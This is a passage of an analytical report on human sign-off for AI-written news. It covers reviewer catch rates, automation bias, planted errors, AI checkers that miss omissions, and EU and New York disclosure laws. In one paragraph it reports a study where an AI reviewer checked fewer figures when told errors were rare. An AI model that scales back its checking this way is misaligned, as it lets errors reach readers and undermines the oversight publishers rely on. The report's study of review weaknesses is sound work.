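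Forty answers and one checker can't establish an error rate, and these tools are more than a year old. But the kinds of error match what newsrooms have found. The AI-written bullets at Reuters were also weakest on attribution, and McClatchy's article about Eric Swalwell got attribution wrong.

An invented court filing shows why such errors are hard to see. It reports that 34 states have joined a lawsuit and that one senator believes the app endangers children. If a summary gives the number as 43, the reviewer can see the mistake by checking the filing. If the summary reads "The app endangers children", the reviewer will find those words in the filing too, and will notice the problem only by asking who said them. If the summary adds that the filing is meant for specialists, the reviewer has no sentence to compare that claim with, and would have to read the whole filing to be sure that nothing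 in it supports the claim.

Errors also cluster, with about three in each of the 12 faulty answers. If a reviewer has a 40 percent chance of spotting each error, the chance of spotting at least one of three is 78 percent. A reviewer who finds one mistake should therefore send the whole item back, because correcting only that mistake would probably leave others.

Reviewers still have a lot to check when they use newer tools. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles from three AI browsers and found that the source article fully supported 82.8 percent of the summary sentences. A language model judged the sentences, and some of the other 17 percent may be harmless background that the article doesn't mention. Even so, a reviewer of a five-sentence summary would usually have at least one sentence to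 question.

### How many errors people catch

Hagar and colleagues argue that errors of interpretation are harder to spot than wrong names or dates, but they didn't test this on people. The best measurement comes from outside news. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions counted, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

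Each of those percentages probably rests on only one or two tables, so some of the gap may be due to the particular tables, though the gap is big. In another table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and about four people in five rejected it.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to news. In the study, 162 people checked AI answers about three science articles from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Each person judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer. The table shows the average time for a correct judgment, and the catch rates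 and false alarms that the published averages imply.

| What the reviewer saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| An AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The three groups had similar accuracy, between 81 and 86 percent. People who saw the explanations accepted nearly every answer and still scored well because most of the answers were right. A publisher that measured only how often its reviewers were correct would not detect this.

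The comparison put the AI explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while participants were told that it would check the answers. A model told to look for faults would probably have helped more. But participants rated these explanations as more useful than the full article, so a publisher that chose its review software by asking editors what they liked could end up with the version that catches the fewest errors.

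Journalists also let AI errors through. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), five student journalists used an AI tool to turn news stories into scripts for short videos. An editor found 34 problems in the first versions of 26 videos and traced 26 of the problems to the AI. The students had spoken these lines on camera, so they can't have simply skipped them. Two professional television journalists made similar mistakes. One filmed a line about "training my own railings" and told the editor, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

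The study counted only the problems that got through, so it gives no catch rate, and many of those problems concerned tone or length. It does show that people can read every word of a draft, even aloud, without questioning it.

### When almost every item is right

Automation bias is the usual explanation for such lapses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that the strength of the bias depends on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for the result. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the standard review of the older psychology research, Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both experts and beginners, especially when other work competed for their attention. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

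People also miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people could still see the rare targets about as well but had become more willing to answer that there was no target.

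An editor checking a pipeline that is right 99 percent of the time is in the same position. If the editor reviews 60 items in a shift, more than half of all shifts will contain no errors. Someone who approved everything without reading it would make the right decision 99 percent of the time. Someone who worked like the participants with matching paragraphs would catch eight of the ten errors in 1,000 items, but would also stop about 157 correct items, or about 20 for every error caught. After a week of holding correct items, most editors would start approving ones they had doubts about, and more errors would get through.

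Improving the pipeline can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipeline gets 100 items in 1,000 wrong and its editor catches 80 of them. A better version gets ten wrong, and the editor, who now rarely sees an error, catches five. Readers are much better off, because published errors have fallen from 20 to five. But the editor still reads and delays all 1,000 items, and now stops five errors instead of 80. By the earlier rule for when sign-off is worthwhile, a check that was clearly worth the time and delay may no longer be.

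*Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI model review AI-written briefs about companies' revenue, income and profit margins. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate went up. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that a reviewer can check less because it expects few errors, even if it isn't bored or tired. A publisher that uses an AI checker can avoid this by telling it to look up every figure, however few errors the pipeline has made before.

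### Planting errors

A publisher can plant errors so that reviewers see them more often. Airport security software already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe's group found that people stayed more alert to rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. That experiment used pictures, not text.

Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, and found no difference in how well the two groups checked the next seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Feedback may explain why Wolfe's result was different, since Beck and colleagues describe no step in which participants learned which of their early answers were wrong.

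Planted errors let a publisher measure its editors' catch rate, which almost no publisher knows, even if they don't make editors more alert. An editor who handles 60 items a shift, with one planted error in every 25 items, would see 50 planted errors in about 21 shifts. If the editor caught 40, the true catch rate would probably be between 67 and 89 percent. The software has to block each planted item even if the editor approves it, or the error will be published.

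The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A publisher that plants only swapped digits might measure a catch rate of 82 percent while its editors miss two-thirds of the errors of interpretation. Some of the planted errors should therefore be opinions with the speaker's name removed, and some should be omitted facts.

### Showing the source

The matching paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment work much like the highlighted sentence in Reuters' Fact Genie. People checked each answer 13 seconds faster with them than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. On answers that drew on several parts of the article, people seemed to do better with the full text, though the difference could have been chance. A publisher could show checkers a highlighted sentence for a single figure and the whole document for a summary.

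Letting reviewers search for themselves may help further. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated how accurate nine AI answers seemed. Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some ran their own search. Both groups with search results rated the false answers lower than the group without them did. Only the people who ran their own search also rated the true answers higher, which matters to a publisher that doesn't want to hold good items. However, the ratings don't show how many false answers anyone would have blocked. The study also used general-knowledge questions that a search engine could easily answer, and searching would help less with a press release that had just come out.

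In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking the work of AI agents missed small but important errors in the long record of what the agent had done. With a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Highlighting passages in a text cannot show what the text leaves out. Clinicians in a study by Bedi and colleagues found only about half of the omissions in medical notes, even with the source document beside them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* and consider it optimistic.

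### Reasons and second readers

Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. That group rejected fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also wrongly rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, about the same as the other group's 66 percent. None of these experiments tested requiring a reason for each approval, as some publishers might.

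People evidently avoid the choice that makes more work. In publishing software, approval often takes one click, while rejection means writing a note or fixing the text, so the design pushes editors towards approval. To reverse this, the software could make rejection a single click and ask an editor who approves an item to select the source sentence behind its most damaging claim. Editors might then reject too much, or learn to click on any sentence, so publishers should test this design on real editors before relying on it.

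Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth and saw no improvement, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more, as those who were sceptical of it caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

A second reader eliminates a larger share of misses when the errors are easy to catch. If two people working independently each catch 82 percent of digit errors, together they catch 97 percent. For the errors that each catches 31 percent of the time, together they catch only 52 percent. Real pairs will usually do worse, because a second reader who knows that a colleague has approved an item tends to relax, as the editors did before AP's alert about missiles in Poland. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals. The second reader should therefore decide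 before seeing the first reader's verdict.

The video study is the only one of these with a second reader in a newsroom. The editor caught lines that the journalists had written, rehearsed and filmed. Coaching seemed to work quickly, since both professionals' third videos needed no changes. That seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training doesn't prevent the problem. But the study included only six videos, and avoiding a promotional tone is easier to learn than noticing a false attribution.

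### AI checkers

AI checkers do fairly well on documents with many errors, at least in research papers and medical notes, where most of the testing has been done. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60 percent of 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. When it checked 60 published papers, people confirmed 83 percent of the 316 mistakes it reported. But those papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. In a pipeline where one item in a hundred is wrong, a much larger share of the reported mistakes would be false alarms.

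Several checkers together find more errors than one does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together the systems caught 93. Majority votes among models did badly on questions about Colombian law, but here one system's flag was enough to count an error as caught, so the others couldn't outvote it. However, false alarms add up too, and Litvak didn't count them. If five checkers each wrongly flag 5 percent of good items, independently of one another, together they wrongly flag 23 percent.

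All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work for a vendor of AI evaluation tools, found the same weakness in medical notes. They had AI checkers score pairs of notes that differed by one error, so random guessing would identify the faulty note 50 percent of the time. The checkers gave the faulty note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing.

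The researchers think that a model has nothing to look up when someone asks whether anything is missing. Rewording the question didn't help much, but it did help to have the software list every fact in the doctor's conversation with the patient and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions caught 37 percent of the notes with something missing and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the good ones. A newsroom could try the same method on summaries of court stories, with a list that includes the charge, the plea and the verdict. If ten summaries in 1,000 lacked an important fact, the software would, at those rates, catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 60 others. Most of the flags would be false alarms, but an editor would have to reread only about 64 summaries instead of 1,000.

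None of these studies compared running the AI checker before the editor with running it afterwards. If the checker runs first, it removes the easy errors and leaves the editor with fewer, harder ones, which people are bad at finding. A favorable verdict can also make the editor less careful, as the AI explanations did. If the checker runs second, the editor judges each item before seeing any verdict, and the checker then examines whatever the editor approved, but the editor gets no help choosing what to read closely.

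For items that an editor must read anyway, such as accusations against named people, the second order, with the editor going first, seems safer. For high-volume items, the software could go first and show the editor only its objections, each with the relevant passage. Editors would soon learn that no objection means the item passed, so some of the planted errors should be ones the software is known to miss.

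### From paid volunteers to editors

Most of the people in these experiments were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for a few dollars. An editor, who knows the subject and has a reputation to lose, might catch more errors. But the crowdworkers had nothing else to do and knew they were looking for errors, and the errors were common. About 30 percent of the answers in Irons and colleagues' study were wrong, as were four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored. The crowdworkers also spent between 25 and 55 seconds on each item, while some Reuters alerts get three seconds at most. A busy desk would therefore probably catch less than 80 percent of errors.

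The patterns are more likely to apply to editors than the percentages are. Editors will also find a wrong digit more easily than a missing attribution, and there is no obvious reason why an AI's reassurance should affect them differently from the participants. But the experiments on checking AI text treated the source as correct, so they don't measure how often people catch errors in the source itself, such as the reports of earthquakes that never happened.

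### Is a weak check better than none?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that weak human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee automated decisions. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who approved the decision. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the oversight works. The public would review both before the system starts.

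Sorrentino and colleagues see a similar danger in newsrooms. They define editorial authority as a combination of the right to decide, recognised knowledge and responsibility for the result. An editor with three seconds per alert still has the right to decide and responsibility for the result, but has little chance to use their knowledge.

Even an imperfect check removes some errors. *For the record*, which is a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Those drafts had so many errors that reviewers can hardly have lost the habit of finding them, so review would help less in a news pipeline where errors are rare. But where errors do serious harm, even a weak check can be worthwhile. In the earlier shooting-alert example, sign-off is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 5.5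 percent of serious errors.

Whether Green's objection applies depends on what the publisher would do without the check. Suppose an automated pipeline gets 5 percent of its court reports seriously wrong, and an editor catches 40 percent of those errors. Sign-off cuts the share of wrong reports from 5 percent to 3 if the publisher would have run the pipeline anyway. But if the publisher runs it only because an editor approves every report, sign-off leads to about three seriously wrong reports in every hundred, where otherwise there would have been none.

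Green's remedy suits the second case, and a publisher could apply it without any new law. Before launch, the publisher would plant errors in a few hundred trial items, measure how many its editors caught in the time they would have after launch, and work out how many wrong reports would still be published. It shouldn't launch the pipeline if it wouldn't knowingly publish that many.

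## What laws, newsroom codes and audiences ask for

Since August 2, 2026, publishers in the European Union have had to label some AI-generated text unless a person has checked it. New York's legislature passed a labelling bill in June, after removing a clause that would have required such a check. Publishing without a check remains legal under both, so publishers still have to decide which items a person should read.

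### Europe's choice between a label and a check

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to disclose when it has used AI to generate or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A news site may therefore let a language model publish court reports overnight without an editor's approval, as long as each report is labelled as AI-generated, though the site would still risk defamation claims.

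The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) officially explains these terms. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines' content on July 20 and said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. Its website now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

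The full text, an annex to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), defines public interest broadly to include politics, courts, policing, health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that the public might debate. One example is an AI summary of a reporter's own article about a town council decision. Text behind a paywall also counts. A school football result probably doesn't count, since few people would debate it.

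Some automated items fall outside the rule because of how the publisher makes or delivers them. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a template like Quakebot's probably needs neither a label nor a check, even though it can produce a false earthquake report. The guidelines also exclude a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked, so the millions of answers from Aftonbladet's chatbot seem to fall outside Article 50(4), though another part of the Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. A portal that only passes on other people's articles, as MSN did with the one that pictured Dave Fanning, has no duty to label them.

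### How much checking is enough

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, at minimum by checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses their authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It isn't enough to check spelling, have an editorial policy, run an automated review or give "cursory editorial approval".

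Redazione Zero's AI verifiers therefore don't count as a review, and its articles on public matters need labels. RADAR checked one item in ten, and if a language model had written the other nine, they would presumably need labels.

Reuters alerts are a harder case. A journalist who spends three seconds comparing a profit figure with a highlighted sentence has checked the main fact, which may be most of the substance of an eight-word alert. But a three-second check also looks cursory. The guidelines let media companies rely on their existing editorial processes and standards, which probably helps Reuters. A regulator or court will have to decide how far companies can rely on them.

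The exception depends on how much effort editors put into checking an article, not on what share of errors they catch. CNET's editors could probably have qualified, despite the 41 corrections, if they had made a real effort to verify the articles. An editor who reads carefully but misses two-thirds of false attributions can also qualify. This is understandable, because a regulator can't easily measure how many errors editors catch, but it means an unlabelled article isn't necessarily reliable.

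Someone must also be legally responsible for the publication. Under the guidelines, the publisher should make that person's or company's identity and contact details easy to find, so that anyone harmed by an error knows where to complain.

### Rewrites, warnings and police messages

A publisher loses the exception if AI changes the substance of a text after an editor has approved it. For example, if an editor approves "Prosecutors say the mayor took bribes" and the software then shortens it to "Mayor took bribes" for a push alert, the alert needs a label or a second approval. A publisher could enforce this automatically by storing the approved wording and holding any alert that differs from it.

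The rule might not cover Apple's notification summaries, the best-known example of this problem. Each summary appeared on one person's phone, so Apple could argue that the summary, like a private chatbot answer, was never published.

Where the label is required, readers must be able to see it when they first see the text, without doing anything extra. CrimeRadar's notice would not meet this requirement because it appears only after a user opens an alert.

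Similarly, an AI-generated safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it. A weather service can instead skip the approval and label its storm warning. Offering this choice is sensible because adding "AI-generated" takes no time, while finding an official at 3 a.m. might take twenty minutes.

The exception for law enforcement is more worrying. The guidelines give the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. The police don't have to label the warning if the law authorises this use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A false warning could cause a panic as bad as the one caused by Hawaii's missile alert, and people wouldn't be told that nobody had reviewed it. The exception removes only the duty to label, so a police force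 can still require an officer's approval, and it should unless the threat is seconds away.

### New York's FAIR News Act

The first version of New York's bill was much stricter. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), introduced in July 2025, covered all news content created "in whole or in material part" by generative AI. A human worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify the content would have had to review it before publication. The bill's definition of news media included weather, traffic and sport, so a language model's report of light rain in Buffalo would have needed the same review as a murder accusation. Reviewed content would still have needed a label.

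The bill also required publishers to tell their staff how they used AI, and it prohibited them from using AI to replace workers. The second round of amendments removed the review requirement. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page shows a section on oversight of AI systems in the first two versions and none in the third.

The third version of New York's FAIR News Act passed the Senate on June 4, 2026, and the Assembly the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025). The votes were 53–7 and 130–1, The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reported. The final text, available on the New York State Senate website, requires a conspicuous label at the top of content "substantially" created by generative AI, or a spoken label at the start of audio, but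 it doesn't require anyone to review the content.

Some news reports described provisions that aren't in the bill's final text. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’* (2026), an article marked "AI Assisted", reported that the bill required a person with editorial control to review AI-generated work before publication. It also mistakenly dated the bill's passage to Monday, June 8, the date of the sponsors' press release. Manfredi (2026), in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, mentioned safeguards for journalism that aren't in the final text either.

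The mistake in Hoodline's article probably came from old source material. In May, the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) still listed human review among the bill's requirements. An editor checking the article against those memos would have found that they agreed, as with the Idaho Statesman's outdated item about the brewery. Reading the bill itself, which is under three pages long, would have exposed the mistake in a few minutes.

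### An exemption for authorship

The New York label requirement exempts only content eligible for copyright registration. In the United States, text written wholly by AI isn't eligible because it has no human author. But Calvert (2026) points out in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* that using AI as an assistant doesn't disqualify a work.

The New York exemption depends on whether a person contributed writing, while the European one depends on whether a person checked the text. Suppose an editor spends twenty minutes verifying an AI-written court report, finds no errors and publishes it unchanged. The report needs no label in Europe but probably needs one in New York, because the editor added no words of their own. If another editor rewrites the same report in a livelier style without checking the facts, the result may be eligible for copyright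 and avoid the New York label, although it is more likely to be wrong than the checked version.

The bill would be hard to apply to McClatchy's tool, which rewrites reporters' stories, because it doesn't define "substantially." For each article, a newsroom would have to decide whether AI "substantially" created the new version or whether enough of the reporter's writing survives for copyright.

The state's attorney general could take a publisher to court for leaving off the label. The penalty would be $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill doesn't specify whether each article counts as a separate offence. If so, a publisher whose pipeline released 1,000 unlabelled articles could owe almost $5 million.

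As of November 4, the bill was among 388 still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). Her deadline is December 31. If she signs it that day, it takes effect on March 1, 2027.

In November Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' answers might be inaccurate. It was one of 21 vetoes in a batch of 61 bills (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). She objected that the bill might violate free-speech protections because it covered artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news media, but its definition of news media includes entertainment programming, so she could raise a similar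 objection.

### Unions and free-speech groups

The unions' best argument is that newsrooms can ignore their own rules. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, a journalists' union, says in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that publishers can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. The sponsors and unions also argue that people have a right to know whether a person or a computer produced their news (Writers Guild of America East, *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, 2026). The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called the bill "an important first step", which is a fair description because much of the original bill had been cut.

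The case for the bill also rests largely on jobs. The bill declares that government has a strong interest in preserving "human news work". That's a reasonable aim for a union, but it gives a publisher little help in deciding which items need checking. A law designed to prevent errors would treat a false accusation differently from a weather report.

Opponents say the state can't force a newspaper to print the government's message. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass, and cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 case in which the US Supreme Court protected newspapers' control over what they print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that requiring disclosure for only one technology forces newsrooms to take a position in a public controversy.

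This objection would have been even stronger against compulsory review, because that would let the state decide how a newsroom edits, whereas a label adds a sentence to an article. A general sign-off rule in the United States is therefore more likely to come from publishers, unions or the threat of lawsuits than from legislation.

Rottman also fears that the power to seek injunctions could be used for censorship. But the text lets a court stop further violations, so a publisher could apparently keep an article online by adding the label. The investigation that comes first is the bigger danger, because an attorney general could subpoena a newsroom that is reporting critically on them to find out how much of a story AI wrote.

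The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) predicts that publishers will respond to the vague wording by labelling everything or giving up AI, and that small newsrooms will suffer most. If publishers do label everything, readers won't be able to tell which stories an editor checked. A label such as LSEG's, which shows customers that AI generated an item "without human review", is much more useful, but neither law requires that wording.

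### Newsroom codes and union contracts

Few newsroom rules require sign-off for everything. The table compares two news agencies, a broadcaster and a press council.

| Organisation | Rule or practice | What decides whether a person approves the item |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Figures from labelled fields can go out automatically, but a journalist approves alerts that a language model drafts from prose | The format of the source |
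| AP | Automated earnings stories went out without approval from late 2014, while guidance issued in 2023 told staff to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material | The kind of software |
| BBC | A journalist approves every local story that AI has put into the house style | Use of that tool |
| German Press Council | Publishers are responsible for AI-generated content as for everything else | The publisher |

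The agencies' rules limit errors in generating the text but are weaker against errors in the source data, because a false report of bankruptcy could appear in a clearly labelled field. The rules would work better if stories on certain subjects were also held for a person's approval.

The press council's rule is about accountability, and a publisher can comply with it even if nobody reads items before they are published. The rule gives publishers a reason to be careful but doesn't specify what that involves.

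A publisher can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which appeared in June 2026, and use it to show that it meets Article 50(4). Regulators will then concentrate on whether the publisher follows the code, and may reduce a fine if it does. Publishers that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

In American newsrooms, the most enforceable rules are in union contracts. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative credits contract negotiations over the last two years with producing the strongest AI safeguards in those newsrooms. Politico's contract required 60 days' notice of new technology that would significantly affect jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products, one that produced live summaries of political events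 in 2024 and another that generated policy reports for subscribers.

The ruling shows that a promise of human oversight can have consequences when somebody has the right to enforce it. Enforcing such a promise also avoids the free-speech problem, because the publisher agreed to the rule. But a union can usually act only after the company has launched the tool, and it represents the staff, so the brewery in Boise couldn't have filed a grievance. Contracts also don't help at the sites that need rules most, such as the Daily News titles with no local editor, where there may be no reporters to form a union.

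### What audiences say they want

In 2025 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, on how comfortable they were with news produced in different ways (*Generative AI and News Report 2025*).

| How the news is made | Share who said they were comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
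| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% |

By this measure, few people want unattended news. But adding human oversight raised the figure by only nine points, while replacing the AI with a journalist raised it by another 41. Respondents seem to have reacted mainly to who wrote the news, and much less to whether anybody checked it. "Some human oversight" could also mean anything from an editor reading every word to a manager looking at a weekly report.

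Other surveys address the question less directly. A 2025 report by Trusting News, which helps journalists earn public trust, found that more than 60 percent of respondents thought news organisations should "only use AI if they establish clear ethical guidelines", according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. That statement is easy to agree with because it leaves open what the guidelines should contain. The FAIR News Act's supporters cite a finding that more than 76 percent of Americans worry about AI stealing or reproducing journalism, but that is mostly a concern about copying.

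General distrust of the press further complicates the results, because someone who distrusts editors may not be reassured to hear that one approved the story. Calvert cites a Pew Research Center finding from February 2026 that 57 percent of Americans had low confidence in journalists to act in the public's best interests.

Another reason stated preferences are weak evidence about harm is that most readers never learn which items were wrong, so their comfort can't reflect the error rate. For example, a person may like a crime app that has sent them three false alerts and dislike automated weather reports that have never misled anyone. Surveys also give every respondent equal weight, while the harm from a false accusation falls mostly on one person, who probably wasn't in the sample. To learn about harm, a publisher would have to audit the items and ask the people named in them.

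Readers' preferences still affect what publishers do, because under the European rule a publisher can avoid a label by checking the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a label drives away 5 percent of an item's readers, each reader is worth 2 cents, and a 30-second check costs 25 cents. For a summary with 2,000 readers, the label costs $2, so the publisher will pay for the check. For an item with 50 readers, the label costs only 5 cents, so the publisher will label it and publish it unchecked. That's fine for a notice about library opening hours, but not for a court report that names the wrong man, because his employer may be one of the 50 readers.
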